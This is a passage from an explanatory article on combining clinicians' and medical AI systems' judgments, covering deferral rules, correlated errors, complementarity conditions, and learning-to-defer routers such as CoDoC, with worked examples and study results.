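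|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| follow the AI | 10 | 90 | 100 | 190 | **190** |
| follow the clinician | 20 | 45 | 65 | 245 | 245 |
| act only if both suspect disease | 28 | 4.5 | **32.5** | 284.5 | 204.5 |
| act if either suspects disease | 2 | 130.5 | 132.5 | **150.5** | 230.5 |

The clinician alone is right about 935 patients and the AI alone about 900, so a hospital that compared only accuracy would prefer the clinician. But if a miss counts as much as ten false alarms, the AI's errors add up to 190 units of harm and the clinician's to 245, because her ten extra misses outweigh its 45 extra false alarms. The AI's total is lower whenever a miss counts for more than 4.5 false alarms.

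When the clinician's errors are independent of the AI's, the best policy depends on how harmful a miss is compared with a false alarm. If a miss is much more harmful, the clinician should defer to an AI that suspects disease and override one that clears a patient she suspects has it. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, she should override an AI that suspects disease when she doesn't, and defer to one that clears a patient she suspects. In both cases she follows the AI on some disagreements and her own judgment on others, so a deferral rule may have to treat positive and negative advice differently.

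### When the AI and the clinician miss the same patients

Now suppose the ten sick patients the AI misses are all among the twenty the clinician misses. Their sensitivities and specificities stay the same, so testing them separately would not reveal the change. But none of the 40.5 patients whom only the clinician suspects now has the disease, so she should dismiss her suspicion whenever the AI clears the patient. She was right to act on it before, even though the threshold was the same. Among the patients whom only the AI suspects, 10.5 per cent are sick, which is still just above the threshold.

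The best policy is now to follow the AI every time, at a cost of 190. Acting on a suspicion from either the AI or the clinician costs 230.5, because the clinician adds false alarms and finds no patients the AI missed.

*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) proposes that hospitals measure how often clinicians and a language model are wrong on the same cases before adopting the model. In its invented example, only the clinician is wrong in 8 per cent of cases, only the model in 6 per cent and both in 1.5 per cent. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71 per cent of cases, so shared errors are 2.1 times as common as expected. The paper suggests that a hospital set a limit on this ratio in advance, such as 1.2, with a stricter limit for cases where an error could do serious harm.

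A hospital can use a limit of this kind to detect overlap, but not to decide what to do when the AI and the clinician disagree. In the 1,000-patient example, shared errors rise from the 6.5 expected by chance to 14.5, or 2.2 times as many, when the AI and the clinician share their misses. The same total could instead consist of 2 shared misses and 12.5 shared false alarms. Then 18.8 per cent of the patients whom only the AI suspects would be sick, as would 19.8 per cent of those whom only the clinician suspects. In that case she should act on both groups. A hospital therefore has to count shared misses and shared false alarms separately.

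Even very different judges are likely to make some of the same mistakes. Amoei and colleagues cite a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson on 27 independently written versions of a computer program. Across a million tests each, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Eckhardt and Lee had already explained that this can happen because some inputs are hard for everyone, so even programs with different designs tend to fail on them. Patients with unusual symptoms may be similarly hard for both clinicians and AI. In screening mammography, lesions that are difficult for radiologists are also difficult for AI.

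In *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026), five AI systems diagnosed 150 primary care cases. In eight cases, none of the systems ranked the reference diagnosis first, and in seven of those eight, neither did any physician who answered. Eight cases is a small sample. The cases may have been hard for everyone, or the reference diagnoses may have been wrong, in which case correct answers would have been counted as errors.

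But in the study by Zöller and colleagues that pooled physicians' and models' diagnoses, the physicians' errors differed more from the models' errors than the models' errors did from one another. A physician may therefore catch mistakes that a second model would repeat. That advantage can disappear if the model sees the physician's answer before giving its own. In a sample of 58 cases from one trial, the model's list included every diagnosis on the clinician's list in 48 per cent of cases when the model answered second, but in only 3 per cent when it answered first.

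### When clinicians with AI beat both alone

Campagner and colleagues prove what must happen when a clinician and an AI disagree for the two together to be more accurate than either alone. Their proof uses the eight combinations of the clinician's first judgment, the AI's advice and the clinician's final decision. Each combination has a three-digit code in that order, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong, and the code also stands for that combination's share of all cases. A correct override is 101 and a wrong one is 010. A correct deferral is 011 and a wrong one is 100.

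The final decision is right in 001, 011, 101 and 111, while the AI is right in 010, 011, 110 and 111. Subtracting the AI's accuracy from the final accuracy cancels the two combinations that appear in both lists:

final accuracy − AI's accuracy = (101 − 010) + (001 − 110).

The clinician's first judgment is right in 100, 101, 110 and 111, so

final accuracy − clinician's accuracy = (011 − 100) + (001 − 110).

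The combinations 001 and 110 occur only if the clinician abandons an answer on which she and the AI agreed. If she always keeps those answers, both rates are zero. The gain in accuracy over the AI alone is then the rate of correct overrides minus the rate of wrong overrides, and the gain over the clinician alone is the rate of correct deferrals minus the rate of wrong deferrals. The two together are more accurate than either alone, which is called complementarity, if and only if both differences are positive.

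If the AI is more accurate than the clinician, only the overrides need checking, because if the two together are more accurate than the AI alone, they are also more accurate than the clinician alone. Overrides improve on the AI's accuracy only if more than half of them are right. At the hospital that tested 500 scans, wrong overrides outnumbered correct ones by ten.

The share of overrides that must be right changes when one kind of mistake does more harm than the other. If a miss does as much harm as ten false alarms, a clinician who dismisses a positive finding from the AI prevents one false alarm when she is right and causes ten times that harm when she is wrong. Such overrides reduce harm overall only if more than 10 in 11 are right. Acting on her own suspicion after the AI has cleared the patient reduces harm overall if more than 1 in 11 of those overrides are right. Both figures come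 from applying the action threshold to her overrides as a group.

Campagner and colleagues apply the conditions to seven clinical datasets. In each study, clinicians recorded a diagnosis, saw the AI's advice and then made a final decision. The table gives the accuracy figures and the number of overrides in each direction.

| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Clinicians with AI | Correct overrides | Wrong overrides |
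|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 | 238 |
| heart tracings (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 | 102 |
| endoscopy, bleeding potential | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 | 649 |
| endoscopy, inflammatory lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 | 350 |
| spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | **88%** | 45 | 9 |
| endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | **84%** | 494 | 345 |
| endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | **80%** | 954 | 251 |

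In the last three studies, clinicians with AI were more accurate than either clinicians or the AI alone. In the other four, they were more accurate than clinicians alone but less accurate than the AI alone. Campagner and colleagues call this second pattern a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI discourages clinicians from correcting it.

The counts do not fit that explanation well. In the four unsuccessful studies, clinicians overrode the AI in 68 to 87 per cent of the cases in which exactly one of them was right, compared with 47 to 73 per cent in the three successful studies. Clinicians in the unsuccessful studies overrode the AI often, but too often when it was right. A more accurate AI also makes fewer mistakes to catch, so a smaller share of an equally skilled clinician's overrides will succeed. Where the team mostly keeps the answers on which clinician and AI agree, the failure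 of overrides does not explain why the team did worse than the AI, because the two are arithmetically the same result.

The ulcerative colitis study shows why the assumption about agreed verdicts matters. Clinicians gave 70 more right answers with the AI than without it, but correct deferrals exceeded wrong ones by only 33. The other 37 came from cases in which clinicians changed an answer the AI had agreed with. Perhaps rewatching the video helped them, whatever the AI had advised.

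Five of the seven studies used a simulated AI whose mistakes the researchers chose, so they cannot show how much a real system's errors overlap with clinicians'. The two studies of real systems, one on spinal X-rays and one on colorectal lesions, both found complementarity. But the large gain in the X-ray study deserves caution, because its counts add up to 288 decisions, and seven orthopaedists reading 12 images once each would make only 84.

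### Why confidence does not settle a disagreement

*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that it is not always safe to follow the more confident party, even when both the human and the AI are well calibrated.

Their theorem concerns any fixed rule that turns the parties' calibrated probabilities into a yes or a no. They call a rule reliable if, in every possible population, it is at least as accurate as the least accurate party. They prove that every reliable rule always follows the same party, except that it may follow another party who gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1. (If the usual party's estimate is exactly one half, either answer is equally good.) Any other rule will do worse than both the clinician and the AI in some population.

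Two invented hospitals show how this can happen. At both hospitals, the AI and the clinician each give every patient either a 20 or a 60 per cent chance of disease, and each is perfectly calibrated.

| AI's estimate | Clinician's estimate | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 100 patients, none sick | no patients |
| 20% | 60% | 50 patients, 30 sick | 50 patients, 10 sick |
| 60% | 20% | 50 patients, 30 sick | 50 patients, 10 sick |
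| 60% | 60% | no patients | 50 patients, all sick |

At each hospital, the AI and the clinician would each make 50 errors alone. An estimate of 20 per cent is further from an even chance than one of 60 per cent, so following whichever of them is more confident means calling every disputed patient healthy. At hospital A, this produces 60 errors, 10 more than either makes alone, while calling every disputed patient sick would produce only 40. At hospital B, following the more confident one produces 20 errors, and calling every disputed patient sick produces 80.

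When the AI estimates a 20 per cent chance of disease and the clinician estimates 60 per cent, the patient's actual chance is 60 per cent at hospital A and 20 per cent at hospital B. Neither estimate shows which hospital the patient is in. The AI's 20 per cent is accurate on average across all the patients who receive that estimate, but it can be badly wrong for those whose clinician disagrees. Averaging the two estimates gives 40 per cent, which is wrong at both hospitals.

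The proof generalizes this construction. A rule that does not always follow the same party must contradict each party for at least one combination of probabilities. Peng and colleagues build populations in which such a combination is common and the contradicted party is right. They add other patients to keep every party calibrated, then combine the populations.

Certainty is an exception because no further opinion can change a calibrated probability of 0 or 1. Peng and colleagues therefore suggest that one party decide by default and the other override only obvious mistakes. For example, a clinician is close to certain if she knows that a surgeon put an implant where the AI flags a suspicious object. The guarantee would not hold if she were only 95 per cent confident, or if she felt certain but was sometimes wrong when she felt that way.

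The theorem rules out a guarantee that collaboration will succeed in every population when the parties know only their own calibrated probabilities and all errors count equally. It doesn't show how often collaboration fails. A hospital only has to make decisions for its own patients. If it records both estimates and the true diagnosis for enough of them, it can learn whether it resembles hospital A or hospital B.

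### Counting the same evidence twice

Agreement between a clinician and an AI can also mislead. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, give the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. The clinician and the AI each detect 70 per cent of cases and wrongly flag 1 per cent of healthy people. If only one of them has assessed the patient and the result is positive, the chance of disease is 6.5 per cent. If both results are positive and their errors are independent, the chance is 83.1 per cent.

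Suppose instead that both have relied on the same shadow on the same X-ray and always give the same verdict. The AI's agreement then adds nothing, and the chance remains 6.5 per cent. A clinician who treats the agreement as independent confirmation will wrongly believe that the patient very probably has the disease. Psychologists and economists call this mistake correlation neglect, and experiments have found it in several kinds of judgment.

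Amin and colleagues model how shared evidence affects a clinician who uses AI. The clinician and the AI each use some cues from a common pool, such as symptoms, test results and past cases. The overlap coefficient is the share of the AI's cues that the clinician already has. She knows how accurate her own judgment and the AI's are, but combines the two as if they shared no evidence.

If the overlap is below one half, AI advice always improves the clinician's estimates, even though she misuses it. Above one half, a weak AI makes them worse, because counting old evidence twice does more harm than the new evidence does good. A stronger AI can still help her, until it is strong enough to do better without her.

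Their formula for the average squared error shows these stages. Take an overlap of 0.6, and suppose the clinician learns as much from her own cues as she already knew from patients in general. Her error alone is 0.50 in the model's units. An AI with a fifth of her precision raises it slightly, to 0.504. One that matches her precision lowers it to 0.467, which is better than either alone. With an AI 1.5 times as precise as she is, her error falls to 0.433, but the AI's error alone is lower, at 0.40. In this setting, complementarity becomes impossible once the overlap reaches 0.75.

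The model is one explanation of why adding a person can make a strong AI less accurate, though this result depends on how the person uses the advice. If a clinician combined the evidence correctly, she and the AI together would be at least as accurate as either alone. Amin and colleagues conclude that if AI improves and people keep using it in the same way, AI alone will eventually be more accurate than a person using it. They argue that the overlap stays roughly constant as AI improves, because a better system draws more cues from the same pool. The overlap could change if the AI gained access to new kinds of data, such as live video of the patient. The model can't yet be applied to a particular hospital department, because Amin and colleagues leave measuring overlap in medical diagnosis to future work.

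A clinician who accounts for the correlation between her errors and the AI's may still not know how good the AI is. According to *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026), she can still be sure of gaining from its advice if she knows that its estimates track the truth at least a little and that its errors are not positively correlated with hers. Giving the advice a small weight then lowers her average error, whatever the AI's exact quality.

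If the errors may be positively correlated, the guarantee requires more. The largest plausible covariance between the errors must be smaller than the AI's lowest plausible covariance with the truth, multiplied by the share of variation in her estimates that is noise. This means that the AI has to track the truth well or her estimates have to be noisy. Byun and Wilder regard this as a step towards automation. They found positively correlated errors between people and language models on forecasting and social-science questions. Asking a model to focus on what others might have missed reduced the correlation but did not consistently remove it. Their data do not include clinical decisions, for which the correlation could be higher or lower.

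### What a rule needs

To write a deferral rule, a hospital needs error rates for each group of patients, calibrated confidence estimates and the correlation between the clinician's errors and the AI's. It also needs to know which facts only one of them has, how much harm mistakes cause and how much time is available.

A rule based on error rates from one group of patients may be wrong for another. If only 20 of the 1,000 patients in the worked example had the disease, 3.7 per cent of those suspected only by the AI would be sick, as would 3.5 per cent of those suspected only by the clinician. Both figures are below the 9.1 per cent threshold, so she should treat none of the disputed patients. With 100 sick patients and independent errors, she should have treated them all. A specialist clinic and a screening programme may therefore need opposite rules for the same software.

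Confidence matters because sensitivity and specificity treat a doubtful positive and an obvious one alike. But a clinician's stated probability may already include her fear of missing something. In a survey of 553 practitioners, the average estimates of the probability of disease were far too high. Nixon and colleagues suggest that some respondents were reporting how inclined they were to act. If so, their answers imply that they considered a miss 15.8 times as bad as a false alarm for pneumonia, 16.7 times for breast cancer and 21.4 times for coronary disease. At a ratio of 16, a clinician would report a 6 per cent chance of disease as about 50 per cent. Nobody has tested this explanation, but if it is right, comparing such estimates with an action threshold set low to avoid misses would count the harm of a miss twice.

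Measuring error correlation takes many patients. In the worked example, the clinician suspects illness in 48 patients when the AI does not. The clinician should act on those suspicions only if more than about 4 of the 48 are sick, and one or two uncertain diagnoses could change the answer. Amoei and colleagues calculate that, at the error rates in their own example, a pair with truly independent errors would pass their proposed test in only 3 per cent of audits of 1,000 cases and 60 per cent of audits of 20,000. To their knowledge, nobody has published the necessary counts for unaided clinicians and a fixed language model on a hospital's own cases.

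The list of facts should cover the information that the clinician and the AI each have. It should include the facts that would make a broken-leg case and the test results the AI has already used, so that the clinician does not count those results again. The AI may also have used old records that she has not read, which is a reason to read them before she rejects its advice.

For each decision, the hospital can set a usual ratio between the harms of the two possible mistakes before any disagreement arises, so that nobody chooses the ratio to fit the answer they prefer. It should allow a different ratio for patients whose risks or preferences differ. Needless blood thinners are more dangerous for someone with a history of bleeding, and some patients would accept several false alarms to avoid one missed cancer.

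Amoei and colleagues recommend sending disagreements to an independent second clinician. The original example, with independent errors, has 152 disagreements. If a second clinician who is as accurate as the first and makes independent errors decides all of them, the total cost falls from 150.5 to 82.8 units at a cost ratio of ten to one. Each extra reading saves about 0.45 units, so it is worthwhile if it costs less than 45 per cent of a false alarm. The saving would be smaller if the second clinician found the same patients difficult, and an emergency may leave no time to ask.

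## Letting software choose which cases go to a clinician

Routing software either accepts the AI's answer or sends the case to a clinician, who usually reads it without seeing the AI's advice. She then doesn't have to decide whether to follow that advice, but the software has to send her the right cases.

### Comparing the AI with the clinician

*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* traces the cost-based form of this idea to a 1970 paper by Chow. A classifier may decline to answer, with a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer and a fixed penalty c for declining. Under Chow's rule, the classifier declines when its chance of error is greater than c. If c is 0.1, it answers only when its chance of being right is at least 90 per cent.

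In a hospital, a clinician still has to read the scan when the classifier abstains, and may also be wrong. The invented example below has 100 chest X-rays of each of three kinds. The hospital sets c at 12.7 per cent, the clinician's average error rate.

| Kind of X-ray | Errors by the AI | Errors by the clinician | Errors under Chow's rule | Errors if the better reader takes each kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
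| taken at the bedside | 20 | 30 | 30 (clinician reads) | 20 (AI reads) |
| standard | 4 | 6 | 4 (AI reads) | 4 (AI reads) |
| taken after surgery | 8 | 2 | 8 (AI reads) | 2 (clinician reads) |
| all 300 | 32 | 38 | **42** | **26** |

Chow's rule sends the clinician the bedside X-rays because the AI misreads a fifth of them, but she misreads even more. The AI keeps the X-rays taken after surgery, which she reads much better than it does. The result is worse than having either of them read all the X-rays, and no other value of c would beat the AI alone. Giving each kind of X-ray to the better reader prevents 16 of the 42 errors, and the clinician still reads only 100 X-rays.

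Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove that software minimizes errors by sending a case to the clinician whenever she is at least as likely as the AI to be right about cases like it. If the software must also account for her time, it should send her a case only when her advantage over the AI is large enough to justify the time she would spend on it.

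### Learning from past cases

The software has to estimate both chances from past cases. Madras and colleagues set out this problem in 2018 as "learning to defer", and Mozannar and Sontag gave it a general form. For each past case, x is the information the software has, such as a scan, y is the true diagnosis and m is the clinician's diagnosis. The AI's diagnosis is h(x). The router's choice, r(x), is 0 if the AI keeps the case and 1 if the clinician gets it. The aim is to minimize the average loss:

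L(h, r) = average of [ (1 − r(x)) × cost(h(x), y) + r(x) × cost(m, y) ].

Only one of the two terms applies to each patient. If the AI keeps the case, the loss is the penalty for the AI's answer, and if the clinician gets it, the penalty for hers. When every error has a penalty of 1, L is the share of patients who are misdiagnosed, which is 26 out of 300 in the last column of the table. A hospital can penalize a miss more than a false alarm, as it does when it sets an action threshold. If the clinician's term is a constant c, the formula reduces to Chow's.

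Software cannot easily minimize a count of errors, because most small adjustments to a model leave the count unchanged. Madras and colleagues instead used cross-entropy, a penalty that rises smoothly as a model gives the right answer less probability. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula for the resulting loss. Mozannar and Sontag objected that minimizing this loss may not produce the best router, even with unlimited data.

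Their alternative treats "send to the clinician" as another possible answer alongside the diagnoses. Training always rewards the model for giving more probability to the true diagnosis, and also for giving more to sending the case to the clinician if she was right about it. With enough data, these probabilities become proportional to the chance that each diagnosis is true and the chance that the clinician is right. Suppose the most likely diagnosis has a 70 per cent chance of being true and the clinician is right about 90 per cent of such cases. The model then gives 0.37 to that diagnosis and 0.47 to sending her the case, so the case goes to her.

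This method trains the AI and the router together, which lets the AI specialize. In an example from Mozannar and Sontag, the clinician diagnoses the larger of two groups of patients perfectly, and the AI can separate sick patients from healthy ones only with a single straight line. If developers train the AI first, it fits one line to both groups, and that line probably suits neither. If they train it with the router, the router can send the larger group to the clinician, and the AI can fit the smaller one well. The benefit should be greatest when the model is simple or the data are scarce.

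Adding a router to a finished AI gives up that benefit, but a hospital often has no choice, because the manufacturer may not let it alter the software and regulators may require the version they approved. A finished AI is also easier to use when no clinician is available, because an AI trained alongside a clinician may do poorly on the cases it learned to leave to her.

### How CoDoC sets the range it hands over

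CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow) is software that decides which of an already trained AI system's cases go to a clinician. Google researchers published it in *Nature Medicine* in 2023. An earlier version of the paper, *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022), describes how it works.

CoDoC needs three things for each past case: the AI's score from 0 (certainly no disease) to 1 (certainly disease), the clinician's verdict, and the true diagnosis from a biopsy or another test. It does not need the images. From these records it estimates how accurate the AI and the clinician are at each score, separately for sick and healthy patients. The hospital chooses how to weight sensitivity against specificity. CoDoC then calculates the clinician's weighted advantage over the AI at each score and sends her the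 cases whose scores fall in the range where she does better.

*Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023) explains that the cases sent to a clinician are those with AI scores in the middle range. For example, the AI might clear everyone with a score below 0.2 and flag everyone above 0.7, while a clinician reads the scans in between.

Because few people in a screening programme have the disease, many ranges can fit the past cases equally well. CoDoC smooths its estimates so that a few unusual patients cannot move the range's limits far. Smoothing gave nearly the same results as simply searching for the best limits when there were many past cases, but it did better on new patients when the past cases included only 26 cancers.

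The table shows sensitivity followed by specificity, in per cent. The researchers tuned CoDoC to several targets, and these rows come from versions tuned to reduce false alarms.

| Test | Clinicians alone | AI alone | CoDoC |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK mammograms, two readers | 67.6 / 96.1 | 64.9 / 93.9 | 68.3 / **96.9** |
| UK mammograms, one reader | 62.7 / 92.8 | 64.9 / 93.9 | 64.4 / **96.5** |
| US mammograms, another maker's AI | 96.7 / 84.5 | 86.7 / 70.0 | 96.7 / **90.9** |
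| tuberculosis, AI from maker 3 | 89.4 / 62.4 | 89.7 / 62.7 | 89.2 / **67.7** |
| tuberculosis, AI from maker 5 | 89.4 / 62.4 | 92.8 / 69.1 | 91.8 / 71.7 |

The UK test used mammograms from 25,856 women, 414 of whom had a biopsy-confirmed cancer within 39 months. In British screening programmes, two people read each mammogram, and a third may settle a disagreement. When CoDoC selected which cases went through this process, recalls for assessment fell from 48 to 41 per 1,000 women, and human readings fell from 2.1 to 0.7 per woman. Dvijotham and Cemgil report a 25 per cent reduction in false positives, though the rounded figures in the table imply about a fifth.

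Dvijotham and colleagues also claim that CoDoC with a single reader, who sees only 15 per cent of the mammograms, is more accurate than the traditional two-reader process. But the combination would miss about 13 more of the 414 cancers than two readers would, in exchange for about 100 fewer false alarms. A hospital that considers a missed cancer as harmful as ten false alarms should keep the two readers.

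In the US test, CoDoC roughly halved the number of readings and avoided many false alarms. But the test set contained only about 30 cancers, so finding or missing one would change the sensitivity by about three percentage points.

The tuberculosis evaluation of CoDoC used chest X-rays from 23,954 people in Dhaka, Bangladesh, half of them for tuning. The X-ray determined who needed a genetic test of their sputum, which was also the reference standard. CoDoC raised specificity for three of five commercial AI systems, by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points, without a meaningful loss of sensitivity. Radiologists had to read between a quarter and a third of the X-rays.

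Routing did not significantly improve the other two systems, which were the most accurate. The researchers checked whether a better router could have helped by allowing up to ten separate ranges and tuning them on the test cases. Even with this unfair advantage, the gain was close to zero. Radiologists may still have been right about some patients these systems got wrong, but the AI's score did not identify those patients. A hospital can run the same check on its own records before it pays for a router.

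The UK and Dhaka results both come from past readings by clinicians who did not know that a router would later select cases. Dvijotham and Cemgil call the research "purely theoretical" and say it did not take place in real clinical settings.

*CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* later applied a similar idea to liver scarring. Radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis, the most advanced stage, and the AI was better at early scarring. A router that used this difference reduced the need for a radiologist's assessment by 74 to 92 per cent.

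### Adding the option of a clinician with advice

A router that assigns each case to either the AI or the clinician can lose information that only the other one has. Pugnana and colleagues show this with an example in which two yes-or-no facts determine which of four diagnoses is correct. The AI has one fact, perhaps from the patient's vital signs, and the clinician has the other from talking to the patient. Someone with both facts would always be right, but either fact alone leaves two possible diagnoses, so the AI and the clinician each have to guess and are right half the time. A router that has only the AI's information therefore cannot do better than 50 per cent.

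*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) therefore adds a third option. Its router can let the AI decide, or send the case to a radiologist either without the AI's advice or with it. In September 2026, Sun, Strong and Noble reported results on Collab-CXR, a public set of 324 chest X-rays that up to ten radiologists had read both with and without AI. The AI assessed 14 possible findings, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs.

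The radiologists had read different images, and none had read enough to train a router for that person alone, so Sun and colleagues pooled their readings into one artificial expert for each condition. The AI alone judged 92.0 per cent of findings correctly, the pooled radiologists without advice 91.9 per cent, and the pooled radiologists with advice 92.3 per cent. The best router that could choose among these three options reached 97.5 per cent and sent 38.2 per cent of decisions to radiologists. A router without the third option reached only 92.0 per cent.

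One version of the router reached 97.5 per cent using only the name of the finding. Such a router amounts to a fixed list that, for every patient, assigns each finding to the AI, to a radiologist or to a radiologist with AI advice. A hospital could test that list without any routing software. The list would save less time than the 38.2 per cent suggests, because a radiologist would still have to open every X-ray to check the findings assigned to her.

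The failure of the two-option router is harder to explain. Sun and colleagues suspect that it overfitted, learning accidental features of a small dataset. But the three-option router had to learn a harder choice from the same 324 images and did much better. The large gain needs to be confirmed on other real readings. Sensitivity and specificity should be reported separately, because overall accuracy does not show whether the router prevented misses or false alarms.

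The three-option router also did best on two larger datasets, reaching 98.8 and 96.9 per cent. But for these datasets Sun and colleagues simulated both the AI and the radiologists with advice, by changing correct answers at a chosen rate for each finding. The results show that a router can detect such differences when they exist, but not that real radiologists would differ in the same way.

### Too few readings to learn from

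The router has to learn where the clinician is more accurate than the AI, so it needs many cases in which both gave an answer and the correct diagnosis is known. In a screening programme with 8 cancers per 1,000 women, 5,000 past cases contain only 40 cancers. If 10 of them have scores in the middle range, the router's estimate of whether the clinician is better at finding cancer in that range depends largely on those 10 cases.

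The shortage is worse if the router must learn each clinician's strengths. Sun and colleagues pooled clinicians' readings, but the pooled result may be more accurate than the radiologist on duty. However, in a test on UK readers it had not learned from, CoDoC improved sensitivity, specificity or both for every reader, so one router may suit many people who do similar work.

As a compromise, *L2CU* (Pitawela, Carneiro and Chen, 2026) groups people who make similar mistakes and trains a model for each group. A newcomer labels a small set of cases with known answers, and the software assigns the person to the closest group. Most of the tests used everyday photographs, clothing or news articles, so it is unclear how many cases a new radiologist would have to label.

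### Scores that change meaning at another hospital

Suppose a router sends clinicians every scan that the AI scores between 0.2 and 0.7. At another hospital, the AI gives lower scores because the scanner is different, and cancers that would have scored 0.3 now score 0.15. The AI clears those patients, and no clinician sees their scans. Chow's rule has the same weakness. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule is no longer optimal when the estimated probabilities are wrong.

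A hospital can reduce this risk by tuning the router on its own patients. Dvijotham and colleagues tested a mammography AI at a US screening centre whose data it had not been trained on, and its accuracy fell. A router tuned on 8,783 local cases, including 139 cancers, still did better than both the AI and the centre's readers. To repeat the tuning later, the hospital needs new clinician readings of cases across the full range of AI scores. Once routing begins, clinicians no longer read the cases the AI keeps, so the hospital would have to send clinicians a random sample of those cases.

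Local tuning may still leave some groups worse off. For UK women over 70, the AI's specificity was significantly lower than the reader's. CoDoC sent more of these women to the reader even though it had no record of their age, but the result was still no better than the reader alone.

A score can also be unreliable for a single patient. In *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022) gave a router information about how uncertain the AI's diagnosis was. For diagnoses of fluid around the lungs, this router sent 36 per cent of patients to a human expert, while a router without that information sent 69 per cent. Both had the same F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of positive results that are correct.

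### Clinicians who behave differently when software selects their cases

Most tests of routing use clinicians' past answers and assume they would answer the same way if the software sent them only some of the cases. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested this assumption with wildlife photographs. Participants judged whether an animal was present in 80 images that a router had handed over. They did better when they were told that the AI had handed over an image but were not told what it had predicted. The message that accompanies a case can therefore change how accurately people judge it.

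The effect was less welcome in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025), a clinical experiment in which 259 US clinicians treated patients in written cases of acute respiratory failure. The AI gave each patient separate scores for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. A patient could have one of these conditions, a combination or none. For half of the clinicians, the researchers hid the AI's wrong predictions and a few correct ones, and showed a message that the model was leaving the decision to them.

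For conditions that the AI got wrong, clinicians made the right treatment decision 62 per cent of the time without AI and 50 per cent of the time when they saw its predictions. Hiding the predictions partly reversed this drop in accuracy. But clinicians then left significantly more sick patients untreated than they had without AI, especially if they had not used AI in practice before. Some may have taken a missing prediction to mean that the AI had found nothing, although they had all confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. Every clinician also did the cases without AI first, so fatigue or practice could have contributed.

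The researchers used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide. A real router would not have those diagnoses, so it would sometimes show wrong predictions and hide useful ones.

Selection also changes how common the disease is among the patients a clinician sees. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients have a disease and the AI clears 700 of the healthy ones. The clinician then sees 300 patients, and 6.7 per cent of them are sick, up from 2 per cent. If she still expects 2 per cent, she may dismiss too many positive signs. Her cases are also harder on average, so reading 30 per cent of the cases may take more than 30 per cent of the time.

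### When to use a router

Routing is most useful for large numbers of similar cases, such as screening mammograms, in which the AI and the clinician work from the same information and later tests show the correct diagnosis. It is also attractive if clinicians cannot tell which advice to reject. At the hospital with 500 scans, when clinicians and the AI disagreed, the clinicians' choices were no better than chance. A router could help there if the AI's score, or something else in the records, identified the 30 patients whom the clinicians got right and the AI got wrong.

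Letting software choose which cases go to a clinician is a poor choice where broken-leg cases matter, meaning cases where the clinician knows a decisive fact that the software lacks. A router may learn that clinicians do better on scans taken after surgery, but it cannot account for one patient's unrecorded implant. If it leaves that patient's scan to the AI, nobody who knows about the implant will see the result.

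Routing is also a poor fit for decisions that depend on what the patient wants, such as whether to give blood thinners for a small clot. It has little benefit if the AI is more accurate than clinicians at every score, as with the two best tuberculosis systems, or if the hospital has too few past cases to tell whether it is.

A hospital can combine routing with a deferral rule by letting the AI handle the cases in which it has proved more accurate than clinicians and giving clinicians its advice on some of the rest. Clinicians still have to judge whether that advice is right.

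## Whether clinicians can tell when the advice is wrong

Letting clinicians override an AI improves on the AI's accuracy only if most of their overrides correct a mistake. Many experiments measure only how often clinicians accept wrong advice, or only how often they reject correct advice, so these experiments cannot show whether overriding did more good than harm.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) measured how often physicians accept correct AI advice and reject wrong advice. Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They then saw a language model's answer with the sources it cited, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. Physicians took the AI's advice 64.3 per cent of the time when they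 were wrong and it was right, and kept their own answer 64.6 per cent of the time when they were right and it was wrong.

The physicians could partly tell wrong advice from right. When they disagreed with the AI and were right, they kept their own answer 65 per cent of the time. A physician who accepted the AI's answer at random in 64 per cent of disagreements would have kept her right answers only 36 per cent of the time.

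The physicians' overrides still did more harm than good. In 219 decisions either the physician or the AI was right, but not both, and the AI was right in 171 of them (78 per cent). Physicians rejected its right answers 61 times and its wrong answers 31 times, so only a third of these overrides were correct. The published counts imply that the AI alone was right 87.5 per cent of the time, about five points more often than the physicians who used it. With the same ability to tell good advice from bad, physicians would have gained by overriding only if the AI had been right in fewer than 64 per cent of the decisions where just one of them was right.

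The questions came from existing question banks, so, as with other written cases, the physicians had no facts about the patients that the AI lacked.

### Experiments with wrong advice

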